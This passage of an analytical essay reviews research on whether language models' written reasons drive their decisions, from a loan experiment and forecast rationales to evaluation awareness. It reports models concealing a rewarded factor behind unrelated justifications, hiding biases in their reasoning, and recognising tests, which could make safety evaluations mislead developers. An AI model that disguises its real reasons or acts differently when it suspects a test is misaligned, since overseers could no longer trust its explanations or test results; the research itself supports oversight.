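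The paper also includes five randomly chosen responses from a model trained to approve only applicants with a master's degree. The three rejected applicants had surpluses of $35, $710 and $1,805, while the two approved applicants had deficits of $505 and $1,530. In all five cases the model reached the opposite decision from the one the applicant's finances supported, though five cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

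### How rewards can preserve useless reasons

The April 2025 post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests why a model might keep writing reasons that don't help it. It compares them to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they have lost their use. Its author is fairly confident in the general account but says parts of it could be significantly wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a single reward at the end has to supervise all the words that came before it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Early in training, the model approves some Canadian applicants by luck. It may have written about a stable job and never considered nationality, but the reward makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about the job. Meanwhile, the model learns to base the decision directly on nationality. After that, dropping the sentence about the job wouldn't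 increase the reward, so training doesn't push the model to drop it.

This explains what happens after one lucky response, but over many responses, a phrase unrelated to the reward should also appear before unlucky decisions, and training then makes the phrase less likely. In an invented example, four of eight responses to a Canadian's application approve it and four reject it. The training method compares each response with the average of its group, so it makes the four approvals more likely and the four rejections less likely.

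| Phrase | In the 4 approvals | In the 4 rejections | Net push for a Canadian | Net push for an American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stable job" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "the deficit is minor" | 3 | 1 | +2 | −2 |

For an American with the same eight responses, the rejections earn the reward, so the signs reverse. On average, training neither encourages nor discourages "stable job", so it stays about as common as before. "The deficit is minor" becomes more common for Canadians and less common for Americans. This would produce the pair of responses that Arditi and colleagues printed, even though the size of the deficit never affected the reward.

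One of their results supports this account. For each rule, they measured the correlation before training between citing the rewarded attribute as a reason and making the rewarded decision. After training, the model tended to cite the attribute more often if that correlation had been positive and less often if it had been negative. The changes were modest, and there were only a few rules.

The same reasoning could explain why nationality never became a stated reason. Arditi and colleagues point out that training can hardly reinforce sentences that the model doesn't already write. Chat models have usually also been trained to avoid giving such reasons. A response containing "approve because the applicant is Canadian" would have earned the reward, but once the model could make the decision without writing that sentence, including it would have brought no advantage.

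One reader of the post expected most useless text to disappear if training penalised length, and suspected that the post's examples came from unusual inputs or from training that rewarded more than the final answer. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably help, but worried that it would encourage the model to pack hidden information into fewer words. The reader's suspicion mostly doesn't apply to the loan experiment, which rewards only the answer (apart from the format) and uses test applications that resemble the training ones.

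Another reader asked whether the account applies to problems too hard to solve without writing anything down, such as a long proof. The author guessed that a model might still write out twenty steps when it needed only four. We can't learn much about this from the experiment because the loan rule is so simple.

### Did the model still use its reasons?

If the reasons were useless, the model should decide equally well without them. At the request of *Vestigial reasoning in RL*'s author, Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to give its decision immediately. Agreement with the nationality rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%. Agreement was 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a decision.

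The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the model can do the work internally most of the time, and it attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is too generous, because the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, which would agree with the rule 50% of the time given equal numbers of Canadians and Americans. The unfamiliar format could explain the loss, but the experiment doesn't show this.

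Arditi and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and asked for the decision again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model usually followed the old reasoning rather than the new nationality. When the model could add to the reasoning before deciding, 75% stayed the same. In one case it added that the income was "relatively high" and changed a rejection to an approval. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, 37% stayed the same.

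A commenter suggested that the model decides from nationality, writes reasons to suit the decision, and then reads the decision back from its own text. Arditi and colleagues accepted this description. It fits both tests, since the model can partly do without the text but relies on it when it is present. It also fits an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which was the source of the loan task. In that experiment, a model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. The model learned to write favourable descriptions for one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other.

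The commenter also expected this reliance on the text to fade with longer training, because the nationality in the prompt is a more reliable guide. Nobody in the discussion tested that. Another reader noted that the reasoning often ends with a conclusion about the applicant, such as that they are likely to repay on time. If it always did, nearly all the decisions should stay the same, and 85% would be surprisingly low.

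"Vestigial" therefore describes some of the text better than the rest. A remark about a stable job that appears for every applicant may have no effect. Calling the deficit minor doesn't help predict repayment, but it may help the model carry its decision from the start of the response to the end.

Other researchers have also had difficulty telling useful text from useless text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models, many of which often wrote passages that people can't follow. Accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the rest was useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, illegibility had no real correlation with performance. Deleting text could also lower accuracy by itself, because it leaves the model with an unfamiliar input. The illegible text may partly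 have come from how a company hosted one of the models. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 with another host and found an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 originally.

### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

A model can also give a useless reason that was never rewarded, if it picks an answer first and then writes reasons to fit. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose the intermediate value 0.8.

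Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for settled answers in five chat models, including the one in the loan experiment. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded each model's internal activations at that final colon, before it had written anything. From 500 training questions, they took the average activations before a "yes" answer and before a "no" answer, and subtracted one from the other:

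w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. The AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In samples of 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, they also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

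| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The activations seem to reveal what the model is going to say. The AUC for Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers was 0.988, even though the model was right on only 67% of these questions. A method that detected only whether a sentence really contains an anachronism would probably have done much worse.

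Cox and colleagues take the low AUC for logical deduction as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because removing the reasoning seldom changed those answers either. A simple method like theirs may miss answers that are already settled. As in the loan experiment, the models rarely needed their reasoning for anachronisms but often followed misleading reasoning when it was there.

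Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and more often than equally large changes in random directions did. Some of the new explanations contained invented facts. One model, pushed towards "plausible" on a sports question, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other explanations stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

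These two patterns made up fewer than half of a random sample of 200 reversed answers. GPT-5-mini classed 47 as invented facts with a valid conclusion, 40 as true facts with an invalid conclusion, and 108 as invented facts with an invalid conclusion. The last group could mean that strong steering had simply damaged the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote the answer itself, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have altered an earlier decision.

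The evidence is weaker for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On GPT-OSS 20B, the AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than steering in random directions did. However, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that in reasoning models, the decision whether to call an outside tool was detectable before any visible thinking, and that steering could influence it. These models may make only some kinds of decisions early.

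Reasoning models don't reliably reveal their biases either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested realistic features such as applicants' race and found as many unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in an ordinary chat model of the same size. In one task from *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to pick an activity at random but favoured those it preferred, and it never admitted the bias in its unedited reasoning.

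### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Training that rewards only the answer gives a model no direct incentive to depend on its reasoning, as *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such training by training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with automatically checked answers.

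Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each word or part of a word and forces the model to answer. If the reasoning has T such pieces, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of them, then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and is larger the more they differ. CIR is therefore near 0 if the model would have given the same answer almost from the start.

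The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model needs the question to reach the same answer from the reasoning. That model receives the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers match and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 doesn't mean the reasoning is right, because the model could give the same wrong answer twice.

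During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and Yu and colleagues say that where it was close to zero, the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. A low score doesn't quite prove this, because CIR would also be no higher than about 0.1 if the first tenth of the reasoning fully settled the answer.

A second experiment supports their interpretation. Yu and colleagues retrained the model on the same tasks but had it answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, this version scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Reasoning evidently helped the model on only some of the tasks.

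Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 explanations were enough to bring CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. This improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same, though it didn't reliably help with tasks the model could hardly solve at first. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when they removed such copies.

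Neither SR nor CIR measures whether the stated reason is the one that earned the reward. In the loan experiment, SR would be high because another model could read that the deficit is minor and the applicant is likely to repay, and conclude "approve" with or without seeing the application. Rewarding CIR would make the decision depend more on the written reasoning, but the loan model could still choose what reasoning to write based on the applicant's nationality. These remedies might therefore make the model's reasoning clearer and more influential without making it mention that the applicant is Canadian.

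## Reasons given for forecasts of real events

Unlike the loan experiment, forecasts of real events have a real outcome to check the reasons against. The model also gives its reasons before the outcome exists, so it can't have memorised the result or chosen its reasons to fit it. A "forecast" of a past event gives less protection, because the result may have been in the model's training data.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model forecast each match 12 times, for a total of 8,736 forecasts: at three points before kickoff, with and without web search, and with two prompts, one asking for a scoreline first and the other for probabilities first. Each forecast gave the probabilities of a home win, a draw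 and an away win after 90 minutes, along with a short reason. A program stored each forecast with a timestamp before the official result entered the database.

The prompt listed the teams, the stage, the kickoff time and the venue, but no results, rankings, injuries or betting odds. If a rationale mentioned any of the missing information, the model had remembered it, found it in a search or made it up.

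### The Brier score

Counting right and wrong answers is a crude way to judge probability forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. If asked for the more likely outcome, both say the event will happen and are right 60% of the time, although Bob is badly overconfident.

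The Brier score does distinguish them. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Alice can expect 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and Bob can expect 0.4. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p,

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

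The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so exaggerating or hedging increases it. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. Alice's forecast was perfect, so her 0.24 comes entirely from luck.

A football match has three possible results, so Schröder and colleagues add up three squared differences:

Brier score = Σ (probability of the result − 1 if it happened, or 0 if it didn't)²

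Suppose a model gives 60% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win. It scores 0.245 if the home team wins, 0.945 if the match is drawn and 1.145 if the away team wins. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. These scores are not comparable with those from the yes-or-no version, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives a 50% forecast 0.25.

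### Web search changed the reasons more than the accuracy

Schröder and colleagues used the language model GLM 5.2 to label the 1,456 rationales from forecasts that were made 24 hours before kickoff and used the prompt that asked for probabilities first. Half of these rationales were written with access to web search. GLM 5.2 applied nine categories chosen in advance, without seeing the results, the accuracy of the forecasts or the names of the models that made them. One person, also blinded, independently labelled 196 of the rationales.

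| | Change with web search |
|---|---|
| Rationales that mention recent form | +68.0 points |
| Rationales that mention betting odds or markets | +60.2 points |
| Rationales that mention injuries or lineups | +53.0 points |
| Rationales with generic, unsupported claims | −18.1 points |
| Average Brier score | from 0.535 to 0.512 |

The rationales changed a great deal and the accuracy rather little. The improvement of 0.023 has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.040, so it is probably real but could be very small. Without search, the models beat the uniform forecast by 0.132, and search added about a sixth to that advantage. (These scores average over both prompts. Other figures in the paper imply an improvement of about 0.026 for the forecasts whose rationales Schröder and colleagues labelled.)

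GLM 5.2's labels agreed well with the human auditor's for seven of the nine categories (kappa 0.59 to 1.00), but for generic claims agreement was little better than chance (kappa 0.10). The figure of 18.1 points for generic claims therefore deserves little trust, although the auditor's own labels also show fewer of these claims with search.

Schröder and colleagues controlled whether a model could search, but not what it cited. Search gave the models form, odds, injuries and everything else at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to recent form alone, even though that was the reason whose use rose most.

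The odds alone could account for the improvement. Bookmakers' prices already reflect form and injuries, and the prices just before kickoff had a Brier score of 0.498. A model that found similar prices and moved its forecast part of the way towards them could improve from 0.535 to 0.512 without using the form guide, even if its rationale discussed form at length. The best model, Gemini, scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, almost the same as the bookmakers.

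Some evidence suggests that late team news is not the explanation. Models with search made a second forecast for each match two hours before kickoff, when they could have found new reports of injuries and lineups, but their average score improved by only 0.002. Earlier injury news might still have helped, since the forecasts made 24 hours ahead could already include it.

Search helped GPT-5.5 most, by 0.035, and GPT-5.5 also cited the richest current evidence. Search hardly helped Qwen 3.7 Max, which searched often but showed smaller increases in citing odds, injuries and explicit sources. These differences hint that the cited information mattered, but two models can differ in many other ways. Schröder and colleagues also observed a search in only 84.5% of the forecasts that allowed one, and in 48.4% for one of the models.

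### Testing each reason against the results

Schröder and colleagues report how often each category appears in the rationales, but not whether forecasts that cite it are more accurate, which they suggest for future research. They have published the forecasts, rationales and scores, along with the keyword list they used as a second labelling method, so anyone could do the calculation.

The simplest test would compare the average Brier score of forecasts that cite recent form with that of forecasts that don't. Pooling all 1,456 forecasts would give a misleading answer, as this invented example shows. In it, 80% of rationales written with search cite form, compared with 12% of those written without search, and citing form has no relation to accuracy in either group.

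| Average Brier score | With search | Without search | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale cites recent form | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.515 |
| Rationale does not cite it | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.531 |

Forecasts that cite form seem to be better by 0.016, but only because most of them were made with search. A tester should therefore analyse forecasts made with and without search separately.

We also need to compare forecasts of the same match, just as we compared attempts at the same problem with and without "wait". Schröder and colleagues ranked each model's forecasts by its stated confidence. The result given the highest probability occurred in 49.8% of the least confident group and 73.1% of the most confident. One likely reason is that models are more confident about one-sided matches, which are easier to predict. A phrase such as "much the stronger squad" could likewise predict success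 only because it appears in forecasts of easy matches.

Finally, the better models may simply tend to cite odds. A regression like d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's, but with the Brier score as its outcome, can deal with both problems if it gives each model and each match its own intercept. The tester would repeat the regression for all nine categories and correct for the number of tests.

The same data would also show whether citing a reason predicts the model's own forecast. For example, models that mention an injured striker might give the striker's team a lower probability of winning than models that don't.

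### Why 1,456 rationales are not 1,456 observations

The labelled sample contains 14 forecasts of each match, all scored against the same result. If a favourite loses to a late own goal, every model that backed it gets a bad score, and the reasons they cited all look bad too. The models' forecasts also tend to agree. For the same match and conditions, the probabilities from two models have an average correlation of 0.943.

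A standard formula shows how much this matters. If there are N scores in groups of k, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, an average over all of them is about as precise as an average over this many independent scores:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Schröder and colleagues don't give the correlation between Brier scores. If it is also about 0.943, the 1,456 forecasts are equivalent to 1,456 / (1 + 13 × 0.943), or about 110, independent ones. All 8,736 forecasts, with 84 for each match, would also be equivalent to about 110. Using more models or prompts adds little information because there are still only 104 matches.

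Before the tournament, each of the seven models forecast the winner of each of the 12 groups four times, which makes 28 forecasts per group. All 28 picked Portugal in Group K, but Colombia won it. Ten other groups had 28 correct picks and one had 26, so 91.1% of the 336 picks were right. If a tester counted every pick separately, any reason the models usually gave for choosing Portugal would appear to have failed 28 times, when it failed only once because all 28 picks were about the same result.

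Comparing forecasts of the same match removes the shared luck, since a late own goal affects forecasts that cite form and forecasts that don't. But the comparison is difficult because the models' forecasts are similar. Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities, and the average forecast scored only 0.0047 better than a typical model. With the Brier score, that gain equals the average squared distance between each model's forecast and the average forecast, and it corresponds to moving about 5 percentage points of probability from one result to another. With differences this small, a cited reason can't make much difference to accuracy within a match.

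In their own tests, Schröder and colleagues properly reduced each comparison to one difference per match and resampled whole matches. The interval for the effect of search still extends about 0.018 on either side of the estimate. If a comparison between cited and uncited reasons were about as noisy, a single reason would have to provide nearly the whole benefit of search to be detected. Halving the margin would take about 416 matches, slightly more than in the English Premier League season that they plan to cover.

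### Reasoning patterns in 55,463 human forecasts

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has already compared human forecasters' reasons with outcomes on a large scale. It used forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could add a written rationale. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions.

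The researchers defined sixty patterns of reasoning in plain language and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. GPT-4o then scored each rationale for each pattern, giving 0 for no evidence of it, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. In December 2013, for instance, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before January, writing that time was running out and that Kim hadn't signalled willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The first reason fits the definition of "timing", and the second looks like "causal reasoning", which means naming something that will influence the outcome.

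Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales. Statistical reasoning, such as working out how often similar events had happened before, appeared in only 19%. Karvetski and colleagues had predicted that statistical reasoning would be associated with better forecasts. They made no such prediction for causal reasoning, because earlier work suggested that it is easier for people but no more accurate. Neither kind was associated with worse forecasts. But a reason that appears in 77% of rationales can't have a lift above 1/0.77, or 1.30, so the presence of causal reasoning could not have helped much in identifying the best forecasts.

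Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single forecast against a matched baseline, the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question:

accuracy = Brier score of the median − Brier score of the forecast

If the median forecast is 30%, a forecaster says 20%, and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's accuracy is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05. For forecasters who wrote at least ten rationales in a season, the researchers also compared each person's scores with other people's scores on the same questions and averaged the results over the season.

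Rationales for more accurate forecasts tended to be factual and concrete, take account of the time left and match the stated probability. In rationales for less accurate forecasts, forecasters tended to rely on gut feeling, oversimplify, look only for confirming evidence or express extreme confidence. Of the 23 patterns clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 went in the predicted direction, as did 34 of the 36 clearly related to the accuracy of forecasters. One exception was "wallowing in uncertainty", or complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better forecasters.

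Individual patterns were only weak signs of accuracy, so Karvetski and colleagues combined them into one score, using a statistical method that drops patterns that add little. They fitted the weights on some questions and tested the score on others. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, which means it accounted for about 4% and 26% of the variation. Older methods of text analysis, such as counting types of words, had correlations of only 0.06 and 0.39.

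The second correlation is higher partly because luck averages out. A perfect forecast of 10% still gets a bad score one time in ten, and no analysis of its rationale could predict when. The score might also reflect a forecaster's circumstances. For example, agreeing with a teammate was one of the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster, but only people in teams could do it, and being in a team may itself have improved their forecasts.

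The score identified bad forecasts much better than good ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third. It rose by only 0.01 over the next three groups and by 0.02 over the top three. A reader could use the score to set aside the weakest rationales, but it would help little in choosing among the rest.

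GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the events discussed in the rationales GPT-4o scored. That could have made the patterns look more informative than they are. Karvetski and colleagues tested this by applying the same weights to 42,809 rationales about questions that resolved in 2025. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46, so outcomes in the training data can't explain most of the result.

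The other concern is again repeated forecasts of one event. Each question has about 150 rationales on average. Subtracting the median score removes much of the shared luck, but not all of it. If an event surprises nearly everyone, all the forecasters who were more confident than the median will score worse than it, and "extreme confidence" will look like a worse sign than it is. Karvetski and colleagues count a correlation of 0.02 as significant at the 0.001 level, which would take more than 15,000 independent observations. Correlations that small are therefore doubtful, though the main results are large enough to remain significant with a much smaller effective sample.

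These findings may not apply to language models. Some of the human rationales were obviously careless, and much of the score's success came from identifying the weakest ones. Models almost always write fluent, orderly explanations, so they may rarely show the patterns that marked bad human forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues also showed only that the patterns correlate with accuracy. Training in probability, which was randomly assigned, made forecasters use more statistical reasoning, but it could also have improved their forecasts in other ways.

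### Reasoning that looks good and forecasts that are good

Some participants in the tournament's final season rated the usefulness of other people's rationales on a five-point scale. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with their own score on the same rationales, then made a similar comparison for the rationales from 2025.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
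|---|---|---|
| Pattern score, final season | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human ratings, final season | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Pattern score, 2025 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings, 2025 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

In the final season, the raters' opinion of a rationale was a very weak guide to the accuracy of the forecast. They tended to rate longer rationales higher (their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although the forecasts with longer rationales were no more accurate. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest sign that a forecast would be inaccurate. In the terms of the lens model, they could see the relevant cues but weighed them badly.

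That comparison was unfair to the raters, however, and doesn't show that people can't recognise good reasoning. GPT-4o saw both the rationale and the probability. The raters saw only the rationale, so they couldn't check whether the two matched, which was one of the most informative patterns. In the 2025 study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the pattern score did, even though raters again favoured longer rationales.

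Yang and colleagues provide a similar comparison for language models. In their system, Prophet Arena, models forecast events that people are betting on at Kalshi, a prediction market. Every model receives the same news reports and current market prices, then gives probabilities and a short rationale. A language model rated the reasoning on a sample of 100 events. It considered the choice of sources, the evidence drawn from them, how well the forecasting model combined that evidence, whether the forecast followed from it, and how the forecasting model handled uncertainty. The Brier scores below are the yes-or-no version and cover 1,367 events.

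| Model | Rated reasoning (1 to 5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with the highest and lowest reasoning ratings also made the best and worst forecasts. Gemini, however, ranks second on reasoning but fourth on forecasts. This is weak evidence that the judge rewarded the wrong things, because the three middle models are within 0.16 points of one another on reasoning and the margins of error of their Brier scores overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 did better than the others because of its ability to combine evidence and turn it into a forecast. Five models are too few to establish that, since GPT-5 may be better at many things. A stronger test would compare ratings and scores for individual forecasts within the same model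 and event.

Copying the market prices in the models' prompts, without giving any reasons, would have produced a Brier score of 0.187, better than four of the five models. When Yang and colleagues gave models the prices but no news, the forecasts were only slightly worse on average than with both. A rationale may earn a high rating for discussing the news thoughtfully even though most of the forecast's accuracy comes from the price.

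## Reasons models give for thinking they are being tested

A language model sometimes writes that a prompt looks like a test and gives a reason, for example that the prompt announces a grade. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. This ability matters because developers use tests to judge whether a model is safe, and the results will mislead them if the model behaves differently in ordinary use.

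A model's reasons for thinking it is being tested are easier to check than its reasons for a forecast, because researchers know which prompts came from tests. They can also check whether a model behaves differently after writing that it suspects a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it.

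### How well models tell tests from real conversations

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts and asked nine models which ones came from tests. The best AUC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models using software tools to carry out a task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

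The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also have a strong general tendency to answer "test", which AUC does not measure. In a separate experiment, six models judged only transcripts from real use, and about half of their answers were "test". Even if they had given that answer for every actual test, its likelihood ratio would have been only about 2, so a single "test" verdict is weak evidence even though the models rank transcripts fairly well.

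Some of the ranking may also come from the style of the replies, which has nothing to do with testing. In the same experiment, the models answered "test" for 41% of real transcripts with replies from Claude Opus 4.5, 53% of those with replies from GPT models, and 60% of those with replies from Gemini models. Li and colleagues attributed most of this difference to style because it shrank when they discarded the original replies and had each judging model write its own. All the models will therefore look better at spotting tests if the real conversations come mostly from Claude than if they come mostly from Gemini.

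The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two benchmarks of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked whether the aim was to get something done or to measure performance, but at least 89% of the time when asked whether the transcript came from a benchmark. Both answers are defensible, because a test can consist of a practical task. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison of several methods that need no access to a model's internals. The methods disagreed with one another on Needham's transcripts, as one would expect if they measure slightly different things.

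### A grading instruction as evidence of a test

Li and colleagues report the reasons that three models gave for their verdicts on one transcript. In the transcript, the user wants a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the prompt mentions that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 called the mention of grading "the most definitive signal" of an artificial setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that a real client would not announce a score. GPT-5.4 considered the same sentence but concluded that the task was practical, because "real workflows include review criteria too".

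The models disagree here about a number that someone could count, which is how often real users mention grading. If they almost never do, the sentence is excellent evidence of a test. If they often do, it is weak evidence, however common it is in tests. (The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. According to the paper, all three models were answering whether the transcript came from a benchmark, but its detailed scores show GPT-5.4 answering "benchmark" to that question for nearly all transcripts of this kind. GPT-5.4 may have been answering the question about practical aims.)

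No study appears to have published this count for grading or for any other reason that models cite. Li and colleagues break their results down by model, question and benchmark, but not by cited reason. We therefore know that models can tell tests from real use to some extent, but not which of their stated reasons are reliable.

The absence of a human user is probably a poor reason for a model to think it is being tested, because companies also send models requests automatically, for instance to sort email. Li and colleagues therefore dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions, which assumed that a real conversation always involves a human user. A model that cites this reason would mistake all of those automated requests for tests.

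A researcher could get the missing figures by asking the models to explain each verdict, then filling in the two-by-two table for each cue the models cite. The researcher should treat all transcripts from one benchmark as a single group, because its designers may have put the same sentence about grading into every task.

### The same cue where tests are rare

Even a reliable count from a benchmark would not apply directly to ordinary use. Tests make up 55% of the transcripts in Li and colleagues' collection, but presumably a far smaller share of what a released model receives.

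In an invented example, 50% of tests and 5% of real conversations mention grading, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The table applies these rates to 10,000 conversations for two cases, one where 50% are tests and one where 1% are.

| | Half are tests | One in 100 is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that mention grading | 2,500 of 5,000 | 50 of 100 |
| Real conversations that mention grading | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
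| Share of mentions that come from tests | 2,500 of 2,750 (91%) | 50 of 545 (9%) |
| Lift | 1.8 | 9.2 |

The cue is equally informative in both columns, but a model that writes "this mentions grading, so it is a test" is right ten times out of eleven in the first column and wrong ten times out of eleven in the second. A researcher who had read only the laboratory transcripts would have good reason to call this reasoning sound.

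Lift rises from 1.8 to 9.2 here because the cue multiplies a very small base rate, but the conclusion becomes much less likely to be true. A high lift is therefore not enough reason to believe the conclusion.

Several cues together can overcome a low base rate. A second, independent cue with the same likelihood ratio would raise the 9% to about 50%. But the cues in test prompts probably aren't independent. A prompt that mentions grading is also likely to have a tidy format and a precise list of requirements, so a second cue would add less.

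An AUC of 0.89 has the same limitation. If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that mislabels 10% of real conversations will catch about 67% of tests, a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If one conversation in a hundred is a test, only about 6% of the conversations above that threshold would be tests. A stricter threshold would have a higher likelihood ratio but miss more tests.

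The likelihood ratio can change too, because students who paste in their assignments also mention grading. If 20% of real conversations mentioned grading, the ratio would fall to 2.5, and the 9% would fall to between 2% and 3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their real conversations come from public sources and probably don't match any one company's traffic.

### Stated suspicion and refusals

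How often models write that they suspect they are being tested depends heavily on the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 responses from each of six open models to prompts from a test of honesty. GPT-5.4 graded the responses and found some sign of awareness in 0.2% to 6.1% of them, depending on the model. It rated nearly all of these signs weak or ambiguous, and only two to six responses per model explicit. By contrast, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests.

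*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) examines whether models' statements in their reasoning that they think they are being tested predict refusals. Its main conclusion is that the type of prompt predicted refusals more reliably than these statements did. The paper reports 32,170 responses from three experiments, the first with eight models and the others with six, but the parts it lists add up to 31,370, so it may have counted one batch of 800 twice. It is a draft report of independent work and has not been peer reviewed.

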